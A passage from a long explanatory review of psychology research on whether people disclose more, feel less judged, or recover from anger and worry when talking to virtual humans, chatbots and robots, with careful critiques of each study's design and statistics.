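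The drawback may not matter when people have little to hide. Someone who holds back in a survey about drinking may happily tell a shop what they want to buy. Jiang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, describe research by Schanke, Burtch and Ray in which consumers were more willing to disclose to a chatbot with human touches, such as humor and slightly delayed replies.

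### Staying away from the virtual human

Most of these experiments lasted one session. Gratch and colleagues cite a dissertation as evidence that people's wish to look good grows with repeated use of a virtual human and fades with repeated use of text. The experiment behind this claim found that trend in when people chose to log in, but not in how accurately they answered.

Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011), in *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, had 25 people, nearly all of them women aged 55 to 68, talk to an animated exercise counselor at home for about six weeks. At the end of each daily session, participants could report how many minutes they had walked the day before. The character asked for this number aloud in one group, and the question appeared as text in the other. Everyone wore a pedometer, so the researchers knew how much they had actually walked.

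People were more likely to log in if they had walked more the day before. This is a way of looking good without lying, since someone who skips the session after a lazy day has nothing to confess. The researchers' statistical model shows how the tendency changed. For each extra unit of walking, the odds of logging in were multiplied by

with the character: e^(0.179 + 0.030 × day)

with text: e^(0.771 − 0.012 × day).

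With the character, the multiplier rose from about 1.2 at the start to about 4.0 by day 40, meaning that people had become much more selective about when they took part. With text, it fell from about 2.2 to about 1.3, so people had become less selective.

It is hard to see why the last question would have had this effect, though, because both groups first spent about ten minutes discussing their walking with the character. The text group also had to talk to the character after a lazy day. With 12 or 13 people in each group, a few people changing their habits could have produced the trend.

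Once they had logged in, people in the text group were more likely to answer the question about walking. But answers given to the character correlated more strongly with the pedometer readings (0.75 versus 0.50). Pfeifer and Bickmore suggest that people trusted the character more or took more time to think. A higher correlation does not rule out exaggeration, because someone who doubled the true figure every day would still have a perfect correlation.

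Laura Pfeifer followed this with a larger study of alcohol, published under her later name, Vardoulakis. In *Social Desirability Bias and Engagement in Systems Designed for Long-Term Health Tracking* (Vardoulakis, 2013), students could answer questions about their drinking once a week for up to 16 weeks, either on an ordinary web form or to an animated woman called Tanya.

In the first week, the two groups reported similar amounts of drinking. The clearest difference was in how many drinks they considered moderate for themselves, which averaged 3.8 with Tanya and 4.2 on the form. This gap persisted among the 127 students who completed at least three sessions, but there was no good evidence that it grew. These students also reported about 0.3 fewer drinking days per week to Tanya than on the form, though this difference could be due to chance. At the end, students who had used the form rated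 their own answers as more honest than those who had talked to Tanya did (5.85 versus 5.4 out of 6), but only 58 people answered this question.

The results are weak evidence that people lied to Tanya about how much they drank. Drinkers may have been more likely to avoid her. Northeastern University's *How to keep them coming back for more*, which reports 375 participants, found that drinkers were more likely than non-drinkers to keep using the form but less likely to keep using Tanya. A clinic that relied on an animated interviewer could therefore lose contact with the patients it most needs to hear from, even if those who stayed were honest.

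Expecting feedback may make people self-conscious, as a face can. Vardoulakis told half of the students that they would receive feedback on their drinking, such as its calories and cost. Among the students who completed at least three sessions, those promised feedback reported fewer harmful consequences of drinking, such as hangovers and missed classes. The feedback may have led them to drink more carefully, but they may also have been reluctant to give answers they would later see on a chart.

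### Photorealistic faces

The animated faces in these experiments were crude by 2026 standards, when software can generate a convincing video of a person and a language model can supply the conversation. In *Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026), 80 British adults completed two personality-style questionnaires and answered follow-up questions from either a photorealistic talking agent or a text chatbot.

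People gave the talking agent more detailed and informative answers and used their time more efficiently, but they were not significantly more satisfied. Some disliked the pauses before the agent replied, and some found it uncanny, meaning that it disturbed them by looking almost human but slightly wrong.

The agent's face may have had little to do with the longer answers, because people spoke to the agent and typed to the chatbot. Speaking is quicker, and Krajcovic and colleagues cite research in which spoken survey answers covered more topics than written ones, but they also cite a study in which people disclosed less in voice interviews than by text message. Isolating the effect of the face would have required a third group that spoke to the same agent without seeing it. The researchers deliberately did not address social desirability bias, which they treated as a known drawback of humanlike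 interviewers, so the extra detail doesn't show that people were more honest about embarrassing things.

A realistic face may be more useful when an agent talks about its own feelings. Earlier experiments with self-disclosing agents didn't establish how much the agents' appearance mattered. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) tested this with 193 university students, who had a short, scripted session with an AI counselor that looked like either a machine or a human. Depending on the session, the counselor revealed nothing about itself, a little about itself, or its own deep emotions.

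Students felt closest to the machine-like counselor when it revealed a little, and less close when it revealed deep emotions. They generally felt closer to the humanlike one the more it revealed. The machine-like counselor seemed less human to them when it revealed a lot than when it revealed a little, which statistically accounted for some of the loss of closeness and trust. Students did not judge the deepest disclosures to be more inappropriate. A human appearance apparently made the emotional talk easier to accept.

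Jang and colleagues measured how students felt about the counselor, but not what they told it. People can feel close to a listener and still hide things, sometimes because they care what the listener thinks of them.

### When does a face help?

A face seems most likely to help when people would otherwise say too little because they are bored, hurried or unsure what the interviewer wants. A person with nothing embarrassing to hide may give a fuller answer to an attentive virtual human than to a blank text box. A face is more likely to bring back the feeling of being judged when the honest answer is short and embarrassing, such as a number of drinks. Attention can't draw out much more detail in that case, but it can give people a reason to misreport the number.

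The military studies seem to be an exception, because PTSD symptoms carry a stigma and people still reported more of them to a virtual human. But Lucas and colleagues compared the virtual human with a written form, not with a voice alone. The virtual human's questions and sympathetic remarks may have encouraged people to talk, while its face discouraged some of them. If so, people might have reported even more symptoms to a voice that asked the same questions and made the same remarks without a face.

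## Do socially anxious people gain the most?

Socially anxious people may well gain more than others from talking to a machine, but the experiments that tested this either were too small to establish it or did not measure disclosure. Kang and Gratch twice found that shy people disclosed more to a virtual human than confident people did. Not being judged by a human doesn't explain either result well, though many people say they confide in chatbots to avoid judgment.

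If fear of judgment holds people back, those who fear it most should open up the most when they talk to a machine instead of a person. Suppose an anxious person would tell a human interviewer four of ten embarrassing facts, while a confident person would tell eight. If a machine halves what each of them holds back, the anxious person will tell it seven and the confident person nine. The anxious person discloses three more facts than before and the confident person only one more, although the anxious person still discloses less overall. To test the prediction, researchers therefore have to compare how much anxious and confident people each disclose to a human and to a machine. If the increase differs between the two groups, psychologists call social anxiety a moderator.

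Social anxiety is persistent tension in situations where other people might judge a person badly, usually with a wish to avoid them. It is more than self-consciousness, because people can be aware of how they look to others without worrying about it. Severe social anxiety is a diagnosable disorder, but the experiments mostly recruited ordinary volunteers and measured their anxiety with a questionnaire.

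### Shy people and a possible roommate

Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure*, recruited 108 adults in Los Angeles and measured their shyness with statements such as "I feel inhibited in social situations". Participants then imagined they were looking for a roommate and answered ten questions from a candidate. The questions were more intimate than most roommates would ask, and included what people felt guiltiest about and their most common sexual fantasy.

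The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to each of three interviewers.

| What participants saw | Who was listening | Did shyer people disclose more? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video of a person | A person working for the researchers | No significant relation |
| Video filtered to show only outlines | A person working for the researchers | No significant relation |
| Virtual human | The Rapport Agent, with an experimenter playing recorded questions | Yes |

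Two coders split each transcript into single ideas, marked the ones that disclosed something, and rated the intimacy of each disclosure on three levels. Biographical facts were the lowest level, opinions and wishes the middle, and fears and sources of shame the highest. The coders' ratings agreed well.

With the virtual human, people one standard deviation shyer than others scored about half a standard deviation higher on disclosure (β = 0.48), after controlling for self-consciousness. Shyer people also used more words. The disclosure score seems to be the sum of the ratings of all a person's remarks, so it may partly reflect how much they talked.

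Kang and Gratch conclude that socially anxious people revealed more to the virtual human than to a person on video. But they compared anxious and confident people within each group, and did not report whether anxious people disclosed more in one group than in another. Anxious people may have told the virtual human more, or confident people may have told it less. Removing fear should help anxious people disclose as much as confident ones, as in the example of the ten facts, but it doesn't explain why they would disclose more.

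Testing each group separately can also make the groups look more different than they are. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.47 between shyness and disclosure with the virtual human. In a group of 36, a correlation of 0.3 would not have been statistically significant, yet the difference between 0.47 and 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

Nobody in the experiment was told that the listener was a machine, which is the most serious problem for the prediction. Participants who saw the virtual human were told that another participant controlled it and would see them as a virtual figure too. If shy people did open up, it may have been because nobody could see their faces. But the filtered video also disguised people, and shy people did not disclose more in that condition. Kang and Gratch partly credit the agent's well-timed nods, but they did not include a virtual human with badly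 timed nods for comparison.

### Human and computer life stories

In *Socially Anxious People Reveal More Personal Information with Virtual Counselors*, Kang and Gratch later varied how human a virtual counselor sounded. The counselor told 40 people something about itself before each question. It told half of them a human life story, saying for example that it was born and raised in Los Angeles, and told the other half that it was designed and built there. The researchers then divided each half into the ten shyest people and the ten least shy.

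With the human stories, shyer people disclosed more than less shy people (13.0 against 9.8 on the researchers' percentage scale, p = 0.046) and felt more rapport (4.6 against 3.2 out of 8, p = 0.036). Their answers were also more intimate, but that difference was not quite significant. With the computer stories, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

The result fits rapport better than the idea that machines help anxious people by removing the fear of being judged. If removing that fear were what helped, the computer stories should have helped anxious people most, because they kept reminding people that the counselor was a machine. Kang and Gratch suggest that anxious people responded to the counselor's smiles, nods and confidences as they would to a friendly person's, even though participants knew it was an animated program.

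Anxious people felt about as much rapport with one counselor as with the other. The gap between anxious and less anxious people in rapport with the counselor who told human stories may therefore be partly due to less anxious people liking that counselor less than the other one. They may have found an invented childhood off-putting. The difference in disclosure works out at d = 0.96, but with only ten people in each group, the true value could be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 1.9.

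### Dread before the conversation

Other researchers measured anxiety itself. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that the experiment in which people felt less tense with a robot than with a human also showed a particular benefit for socially anxious people. In that experiment, 19 Japanese students talked about themselves for five minutes to a robot and for five minutes to a person. Both the robot and the person played a counselor, nodding and making short sounds to show attention. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the students thought it was automatic.

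The more anxious students showed a clear extra benefit from the robot only before the conversations. When students learned whom they were about to meet, the seven more anxious ones felt less anxious about the robot than about the person. After the conversations, students were less tense with the robot regardless of how socially anxious they generally were. The human counselor was always of the opposite sex, which may have made meeting a person more daunting than usual.

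*Social buffering of human fear is shaped by gender, social concern* (Qi, Bruch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether silent company calms people. The researchers played frightening sounds to volunteers who were either alone or with a stranger of the same sex who sat facing away from them. They measured how much the volunteers' skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating, and asked how much they worried about blushing, trembling or sweating in front of others.

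The stranger's presence calmed women less if they had more of these worries. In a second study, 51 women heard the sounds in virtual reality, about half of them with a virtual woman they knew nobody controlled. She calmed them whether or not they worried about how they appeared to others. This supports the idea that a virtual companion worries anxious people less than a real one does. But the researchers did not randomly assign women to real or virtual company. They also measured skin conductance, and the women did not confide anything to the companion, who did not look at them.

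*Presence of Virtual Characters with Specific Traits Can Reduce Physical Anxiety Responses* (Linkamp, 2025) describes a follow-up in which a virtual wooden mannequin calmed women about as well as a virtual woman did, but only when the researchers had said that it could receive an alert if the participant felt unwell. A virtual man introduced in the same way had the opposite effect. These results suggest that a figure needs to be more than harmless. The women apparently needed to see it as someone who might help them, and a listener with no interest in them would not meet that need.

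### Less fear on average, but for whom?

Much larger experiments have found that people fear judgment from AI less than from other people, but they did not test whether anxious people benefit most. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) asked 600 people in one experiment and 1,099 in another to imagine arriving late for work and being scolded by a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about how this made them feel, then heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but some thought it came from an AI system and others from a person.

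People were less afraid of being judged by the AI, with effects of d = 0.44 and d = 0.34. These are close to the corrected 0.39 for the 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California. It made no clear difference whether the supposed person was a coworker or a stranger at a support hotline. The questionnaire had the same weakness as in 2014, since people can deny fearing a program's judgment without feeling calmer.

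Finding out who benefits most takes far more participants than finding an average benefit. An experiment needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.39. If the effect were 0.52 for the more anxious half of the population and 0.26 for the rest, an experiment would need about 1,900 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference, because it must estimate and compare two effects. Kang and Gratch's studies had 108 and 40 participants. The study in which service members with milder symptoms seemed to gain more from a virtual interviewer had 126, and it divided them by symptoms rather than by fear of judgment.

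Anxious people may also fear a machine's judgment more than others do. In a pilot study, Raveendhran and Foulk asked 199 people how capable they thought humans and AI systems were of judging people negatively. The average rating was 6.2 out of 7 for humans and 3.8 for AI, near the middle of the scale, so people did not rule out being judged by AI.

*The Roles of Verbal Socialness and Visual Anthropomorphism*, a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, examined fear of judgment among users of counseling chatbots. Users who saw more of a mind in the chatbot felt closer to it but also feared its judgment more. Among more socially anxious users, but not less anxious ones, how much of a mind they saw depended on the combination of a sociable style and a humanlike appearance. Making a chatbot more human to win over anxious users may therefore also make them more afraid of being judged.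 However, the link between seeing a mind and fearing its judgment is only a correlation, and people who expect to be judged may be quicker to see a mind in a chatbot.

### The reasons people give

People who confide in language models often tell researchers that they want to avoid being judged. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used language models for support. Eleven talked about wanting a listener that would not judge them. One felt free to tell ChatGPT things they had held back from a therapist. Another, who described himself as sensitive and quiet, said he could discuss sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot but would find it very embarrassing to raise with a counselor or doctor.

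Other reasons were just as common. Eleven people also valued getting an immediate answer, including one who faced a wait of four months or more for professional help. Some did not want to burden the people close to them. One participant, whose father had cancer, talked to ChatGPT every day to avoid adding to his father's worries. A person can have this reason to keep quiet around family without fearing their disapproval.

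Sharmin and Afrin (2026), in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy*, surveyed 109 mothers and pregnant women, most of them South Asian, about parenting groups on Facebook. 41% said they avoided asking questions in the groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and preferred a language model, and another 23% said "maybe". One mother, who sometimes lost her temper and shouted at her children, did not want to ask a group for help because she thought people would call her a horrible mother. Posting anonymously did not solve the problem for everyone, because a group's administrators can still see who wrote the post.

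In nuclear families, 28% of mothers avoided the groups, compared with 62% of the others, most of whom lived with extended family. Mothers living in their home country also avoided them more than those abroad (52% against 24%). Sharmin and Afrin suggest that relatives and acquaintances are more likely to see these mothers' posts. If so, fear of judgment depends on who might be watching as well as on personality. But mothers abroad may also use the groups more because they have fewer people nearby to ask.

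Neither study measured social anxiety. Their small, self-selected samples can show what reasons people give and in which situations, but not how much more people disclose or how common each reason is. Purohit and Heuer selected people who had used a language model for support in the past week, which left out anyone who had tried one and given up. Sharmin and Afrin recruited mainly through Facebook groups, so they probably missed mothers who had left Facebook. Their main question combined avoiding groups with preferring language models, and only 20 women answered the open questions.

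### Or do anxious people just avoid people?

Anxious people might choose machines simply to avoid human contact, without disclosing more to the machine. In *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, users of the mental health chatbot Clare said their main motives included avoiding face-to-face contact and managing nervousness and embarrassment. According to *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, anxious people compensate by using chatbots in place of conversations they find too stressful, because a chatbot replies warmly and lets them set the pace.

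People often avoid others because they fear being judged. But avoidance affects whether someone starts a conversation with a machine, while the prediction is about what they say once it has started. The robot experiment fits avoidance well, because the advantage specific to anxious students came before they had spoken to anyone. Kang and Gratch's results are harder to explain by avoidance, because participants did not choose their interviewer.

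People who are guarded with other people may also be guarded with a chatbot. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), an interview study, found that students' use of chatbots closely resembled how they dealt with people. The resemblance has limits, though, because some students told a chatbot about conflicting thoughts that they did not feel safe sharing with a romantic partner.

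Machines probably make it easier for socially anxious people to start a conversation. It is reasonable to guess that they also disclose more than others once it starts, but the evidence is weak. An easier start could still matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, though a person who always turns to a machine gets no practice with people. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes a chatbot designed to help with this by guiding people through imagining a situation they dread, again and again, until it frightens them less. Nineteen people with symptoms of social anxiety tried it, too few to tell whether they would later avoid other people less.

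## Does talking to a virtual human reduce anger and worry?

People feel less angry and less worried just after they tell a virtual human what upset them. It is unclear how much of this relief comes from the virtual human, because the main experiment had no group that did something else. There is also little evidence that the relief lasts.

### Comfort and a new perspective

Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, has found that people share 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone else. He thinks that talking about a feeling is not enough to get rid of it, though most people believe it is.

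In his account, an event keeps upsetting people as long as they think about it in the same way. Someone who has missed a promotion may still want the job, may have believed that hard work is always rewarded, and may take the decision as an insult. Describing the event again brings back these thoughts and the anger with them. To recover, the person has to change some of these thoughts, perhaps by finding a less insulting explanation for the decision.

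A listener can give emotional support by comforting people and telling them that their feelings make sense. This should make them feel closer to the listener and calmer for a while. A listener can also give cognitive support by helping them see the situation differently, which should help them recover. The examples below are invented.

| What the speaker says | Emotional support | Cognitive support |
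|---|---|---|
| "My sister told everyone my news before I could." | "That must have hurt. Anyone would be angry." | "Could she have been so happy for you that she didn't think?" |
| "I'm sure I'm going to fail this exam." | "That sounds exhausting. I'm sorry." | "You passed the last three. What would happen if you did fail this one?" |

People often don't want cognitive support when they are most likely to talk. Rimé, Paez and colleagues explain in *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations* that people do most of their talking soon after an event, when they are not ready to give up their goals or change their minds about what happened. Listeners tend to go along with this reluctance. According to Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019), in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, listeners consistently assume the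 speaker wants comfort.

In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, Nils and Rimé (2012) tested this account with 89 people, who each came to the laboratory with a friend, partner or sibling. Each participant watched a disturbing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with their companion for five to ten minutes. The researchers had secretly told some companions to be sympathetic and others to stay emotionally neutral. They had also told half of each group to offer a more positive view, for example by pointing out that the footage had helped to close the cattle markets it showed. Two days later, participants watched the film again.

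In the table, each participant counts once in the columns about comfort and once in the columns about a new view.

| Average rating | Comfort | No comfort | New view | No new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset, just after talking (1 to 10) | 7.01 | 6.23 | 6.17 | 7.10 |
| Upset, after the second viewing | 6.61 | 6.16 | 5.70 | 7.08 |
| Closeness to companion, just after talking (1 to 7) | 6.46 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.18 |
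| Closeness to companion, two days later | 6.22 | 6.08 | 6.10 | 6.20 |

People whose companions offered a new view were less upset immediately (d ≈ 0.5) and two days later (d ≈ 0.6). People whose companions comforted them felt closer to their companions but were more upset at first, and neither difference was significant two days later. They also tended to rate the conversation as more helpful, although it had not made them less upset.

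These results fit Rimé's account well, but the companions who offered a new perspective also passed on good news. Learning that the cattle markets had closed might cheer someone up without changing their perspective. The experiment also can't show that talking with a sympathetic listener is worse than not talking at all, because everyone in it talked to someone.

An earlier experiment that Nils and Rimé describe did include people who didn't talk. After watching an upsetting film, participants talked to a listener who challenged their view of it, talked to a supportive listener, talked alone, or said nothing. Only those who talked to the challenging listener recovered better than those who said nothing.

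### Talking to Julie

Lisanne Pauw and colleagues, including Gratch and Lucas, tested both kinds of support with a virtual human in *The avatar will see you now* (2022). They recruited 115 people in Los Angeles through Craigslist, and each talked about two upsetting experiences.

*Talking with a virtual human might help to reduce negative emotions* (Manis, 2022) describes a study in which participants recalled an event that had made them angry or worried and answered questions about it. They then talked to Julie, a virtual woman who seemed to be sitting in a therapist's office. Julie asked some introductory questions, brought up the event, and gave either emotional or cognitive support. Participants rated their feelings before and after each of the two conversations.

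A hidden experimenter operated Julie. The researchers let participants assume that Julie was automatic, without saying whether this was true. Because they did not tell any participants that a person was in control, the experiment cannot show whether believing that no human was listening made Julie more helpful.

Julie followed the same steps for anger and for worry. According to *Improving counseling effectiveness with virtual counselors through nonverbal compassion* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), emotional support included remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that", and cognitive support included remarks such as "It sounds like you're learning, though."

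After talking to Julie, people felt less of the anger or worry they had come to discuss, and their general mood improved. The conversations helped about as much with anger as with worry. The two kinds of support also brought similar relief, and people found them equally effective and felt about equally close to Julie with either one.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would like to keep talking to Julie while someone fetched their payment. Of those who had received emotional support, 34.5% said yes, compared with 43.1% of those who had received cognitive support. That is about 20 people versus 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither this choice nor the ratings show a preference for emotional support, although Choi and colleagues write that Pauw's participants preferred it.

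In both groups, most people turned down more time with Julie, even though the alternative was presumably to wait alone. This suggests that most of them did not value Julie's company very much, although they may have felt better and had nothing more to say.

Rimé's account predicts that emotional support would make people feel closer to Julie and that cognitive support would do more to reduce their anger and worry. Pauw and colleagues found neither difference, but with about 58 people receiving each kind of support, a simple comparison would miss a small true difference (d = 0.2) about four times in five.

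Julie's cognitive support may also have been too mild to work as Rimé describes. In Nils and Rimé's study, companions gave several specific reasons to see the film differently. Telling someone they seem to be learning from a bad experience is kind but offers little new, and some people may have taken it as comfort.

### Would people have felt better anyway?

Without a comparison group, it is hard to say what effect talking to Julie had. Participants first rated their anger or worry just after recalling the event, when the memory had probably intensified it. The feeling might have faded over the next few minutes even without the conversation.

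Suppose people rate their anger at 70 out of 100 after recalling an argument and at 50 after talking to Julie. If another group's ratings fell from 70 to 55 after sitting quietly for the same time, talking to Julie would account for only 5 of the 20 points. If the other group's ratings stayed at 70, it could account for all 20.

Talking may help even if nobody answers, so a comparison with a group that only waits would not show whether Julie's responses make a difference. There is evidence that putting feelings into words, which psychologists call *affect labeling*, can make them less intense. To test whether this explains the benefit, some participants could describe the event aloud to a blank screen. Others could chat with Julie about something trivial, which would show whether a pleasant distraction works just as well.

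Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. After several minutes with a sympathetic virtual human, people asked to rate their anger again may give a lower number to be polite.

People can also believe that a conversation has helped when they have not recovered any better. *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* (Zech and Rimé, 2005) reports two experiments that compared people who talked about an upsetting event with people who talked about something trivial. The second experiment also had a group that did not talk. Those who talked about the upsetting event said they had benefited more, but they did not recover significantly better.

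The same thing happens with psychological debriefing, which aims to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder by having disaster survivors meet in a group soon afterward and describe what they went through. Rimé, Paez and colleagues report that reviews of controlled trials consistently found no reduction in symptoms, though participants generally said the sessions had helped them.

Pauw and colleagues asked people how strong their emotion was, which gives better evidence than asking whether the conversation helped. But they asked immediately afterward, when even Rimé would expect some relief. A stronger test would be to remind people of the event a few days later and ask whether it still makes them as angry or worried.

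Other studies do suggest that an agent can add to the benefit of putting feelings into words. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from confiding in a robot than from writing in a journal or on social media. Choi and colleagues cite research in which a virtual counselor helped people more than talking into a voice recorder or camera did. The recorder comparison is more useful for judging Julie because both groups spoke aloud.

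### Is advice easier to take from a machine?

Pauw and colleagues suggest that virtual humans could have "unique potential in reducing sharers' resistance to cognitive support". This would be valuable if Rimé is right that people need a new perspective to recover but resent getting one from friends.

There are good reasons to think that talking to a virtual human might reduce anger and worry. If you're angry at your boss and a friend says your boss may have had a point, the friend can seem to be taking your boss's side, or to be tired of hearing about it. A virtual human doesn't know your boss and can't get tired of you. People may also find it easier to admit to a virtual human that they were partly wrong.

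But people may also take advice less seriously when they think it comes from a program. A friend who has been through a divorce can say from experience that life gets better, but the same words from Julie might seem empty.

We can't tell from the experiment with Julie which effect is stronger, because nobody received the same advice from a human. People accepted cognitive support from Julie about as well as emotional support, but they might have accepted such gentle remarks equally well from a friend. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, people whose companions offered a new view of the film felt no less close to them and rated the conversation no less helpful. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because it may be easier to accept another view of a film than of an argument with one's sister.

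The kind of support people want may also affect how much the conversation helps. Choi and colleagues' virtual counselor offered only emotional support, and four participants gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. Three of them had wanted emotional support, and their anger fell a lot. The fourth had wanted cognitive support and became only slightly less angry. Four people are too few to support a conclusion, but a future experiment could ask participants beforehand which kind they want.

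Researchers could test Pauw and colleagues' suggestion by having all participants talk to the same virtual human about a recent event. They would tell half of the participants that a person controlled it and the other half that a program did, and randomly assign people within each half to emotional or cognitive support. If the suggestion is right, people should prefer emotional to cognitive support when they think it comes from a person, and this preference should be weaker when they think it comes from a program.

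This would take a large experiment. Suppose people rate cognitive support 0.4 standard deviations lower than emotional support when they think they are talking to a person, but rate the two equally when they think they are talking to a program. Researchers would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this pattern, roughly seven times as many as talked to Julie. They would also need a group that received the same advice from real friends, since people may not mind advice from a stranger.

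### A computer that apologized

A much older experiment had the kind of comparison groups Pauw's lacked. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) tested whether a computer could relieve frustration it had caused. They told 70 people they could win $100 for testing a new online game. For half of them, the game's character kept freezing while the clock ran.

After five minutes, participants answered questions on the computer about the game. The first version did not mention feelings and gave people no chance to report the delays. The second let them describe the problem and how they felt about it. The third asked mostly the same questions as the second but also responded to the answers. If someone reported being very frustrated, the computer displayed "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game" and asked whether that was right. It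 then displayed messages expressing empathy and apologizing for the computer's part in the bad experience.

Everyone then played a version of the game without delays. The researchers had designed the game to be boring, and players could stop after three minutes or continue for up to 20. People who had received sympathy played longer than those whose feelings the computer had ignored (d of about 0.8) and those who had only vented (d of about 1.2). Venting was no better than being ignored, as Rimé would expect.

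Klein and colleagues conclude that the computer relieved people's frustration. But the computer's sympathy also made people play longer when they had experienced no delays and so had much less frustration to relieve. They may have liked the computer more, or felt it would be rude to leave soon after it had been considerate. Nass's finding that people are polite to computers makes the second explanation plausible.

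The researchers did not follow up with anyone after the session. It is also unclear whether the result applies to anger at other people, because the computer was apologizing for something it had done, whereas Julie could only say she was sorry about what someone else had done. A company could use this kind of sympathy to keep annoyed customers using a bad product. Klein and colleagues discuss the potential for misuse in a longer account of the experiment.

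### Does a more expressive agent help more?

Several researchers have compared different versions of the same agent. These experiments can show whether a particular feature helps, but not whether the agent is better than nothing.

Choi and colleagues asked 40 people to talk about something a relative or close friend had done that still made them angry. A virtual woman controlled by a hidden operator made the same sympathetic remarks to everyone in the same recorded voice. With half of them, she also made regular eye contact, frowned or smiled to match the story, and nodded 6 to 12 times a minute. With the rest, she did not hold eye contact, made random facial expressions and nodded poorly.

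Afterward, people's anger averaged 35.0 out of 100 with the expressive counselor and 54.6 with the less expressive one. These figures make sense only as the levels of anger that remained. Choi and colleagues describe them as reductions in anger, but that would mean the less expressive counselor had worked better.

The difference is very large (d of about 1.3), but part of it may be due to how odd the less expressive counselor was. A listener who makes random faces while you describe a painful argument is worse than one who does nothing. One participant thought this counselor's attempts at comfort sounded insincere and sarcastic. Even so, people felt less angry after talking to either counselor, which again suggests that some of the relief comes from talking or the passage of time.

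People rated the expressive counselor much higher for empathy (5.1 against 2.6 out of 7) but found it no easier to talk to about personal matters (3.6 in both groups). The counselor's expressions therefore seem to have affected how people felt about its response rather than how willing they were to confide in it. Choi and colleagues measured people's feelings only once after the conversation, so they do not know whether the difference lasted.

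*The Effect of Variations in Emotional Expressiveness on Social Support* found no such benefit in an experiment with a virtual "buddy" designed to comfort victims of cyberbullying. The buddy's four versions expressed emotion in words, through the face and body, in both ways or not at all. People felt the buddy conveyed support, but the versions did not differ significantly in how effective or supportive they seemed. The least expressive version still offered comfort, so it was probably less off-putting than Choi and colleagues' random expressions.

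*Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human* (Loveys, Sagar and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, with results from 195 adults in New Zealand. Participants spent 15 minutes exchanging personal information with Holly, an automated virtual woman. The 28 questions began with people's names and became more intimate. Holly had an emotional face, a neutral face or no face, combined with either an emotional or a neutral voice.

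Afterward, participants rated how stressed they felt from 0 to 100. Men reported much less stress if they had talked to a voice with a blank screen (17.6) than if they had seen a neutral face (34.4) or an emotional one (33.1). Women tended to report more stress with the blank screen (35.0) than with the neutral face (24.1). The type of face also affected how lonely people felt, again in opposite directions for men and women.

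The men's results fit the earlier evidence that a face can bring back the feeling of being judged, but the women's do not. Holly was always a young woman, so the men might have reacted differently to a male face. Heart rate and skin temperature did not differ significantly between the versions, so the evidence that stress differed comes from what people reported.

Some of these results are probably flukes. Loveys and colleagues analyzed eight outcomes, and for each one they tested the effects of face, voice, gender and every combination of the three. Seven of those 56 tests were significant, but about three would be expected to be significant by chance. The researchers had not predicted that a neutral face would be best for women, so another experiment should confirm this before anyone designs an agent around it.

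Unexpectedly, people thought Holly was more caring with the emotional voice but felt less supported than they did without it (59.2 against 65.8 out of 100). Loveys and colleagues point out that the emotion matched Holly's own lines, not what the participant had just said, which may help explain why it failed. A listener who sounds joyful about her own weekend after you have described feeling lonely may seem warm without being much help.

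Every group in Loveys and colleagues' study talked to Holly. They measured stress before the conversation but compared only the scores from afterward, so their results don't show whether the conversation reduced stress. They also took their final measurements right after the conversation.

### Ten conversations with a robot

The longest of these trials, *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, lasted five weeks. In it, 34 people in Britain who looked after a sick, disabled or elderly relative or friend had ten video calls with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. In each call, Pepper asked three questions about everyday topics such as work, money, health and social life. Its questions and remarks were scripted, so participants could talk to it but received little advice.

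Participants talked more as the weeks went by. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the average answer grew from about 52 words in the first call to 111 in the last. Longer answers are not necessarily more intimate, as other experiments showed, but participants also felt they were disclosing more.

Mood improved from 4.90 before a call to 5.24 after it on a scale from 1 to 7, a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People did not arrive in a better mood for later calls than for earlier ones, so the improvement seems to have worn off between sessions.

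Stress fell from 3.96 before the first call to about 3.54 at the fifth and 3.72 at the tenth. Participants also reported feeling less lonely over time. But they felt as burdened by caring for someone as before, which is unsurprising because the robot didn't reduce their work.

The trial had no comparison group, so stress may have fallen for reasons other than talking to Pepper. People often volunteer for a study when life is especially hard, and things may then improve without any help. Regular appointments might also have helped, whatever people did during them. The researchers took no measurements after the tenth call.

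Participants also reported accepting their situation more, seeing it more positively and blaming others less. If Pepper caused these changes, people can find a new perspective without a listener who suggests one. Having to describe their lives may have been enough to make participants reconsider them. But only these three of the nine ways of coping changed significantly (p = 0.024, 0.045 and 0.047), and none of the changes would remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests.

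| Trial | Compared with | Main result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
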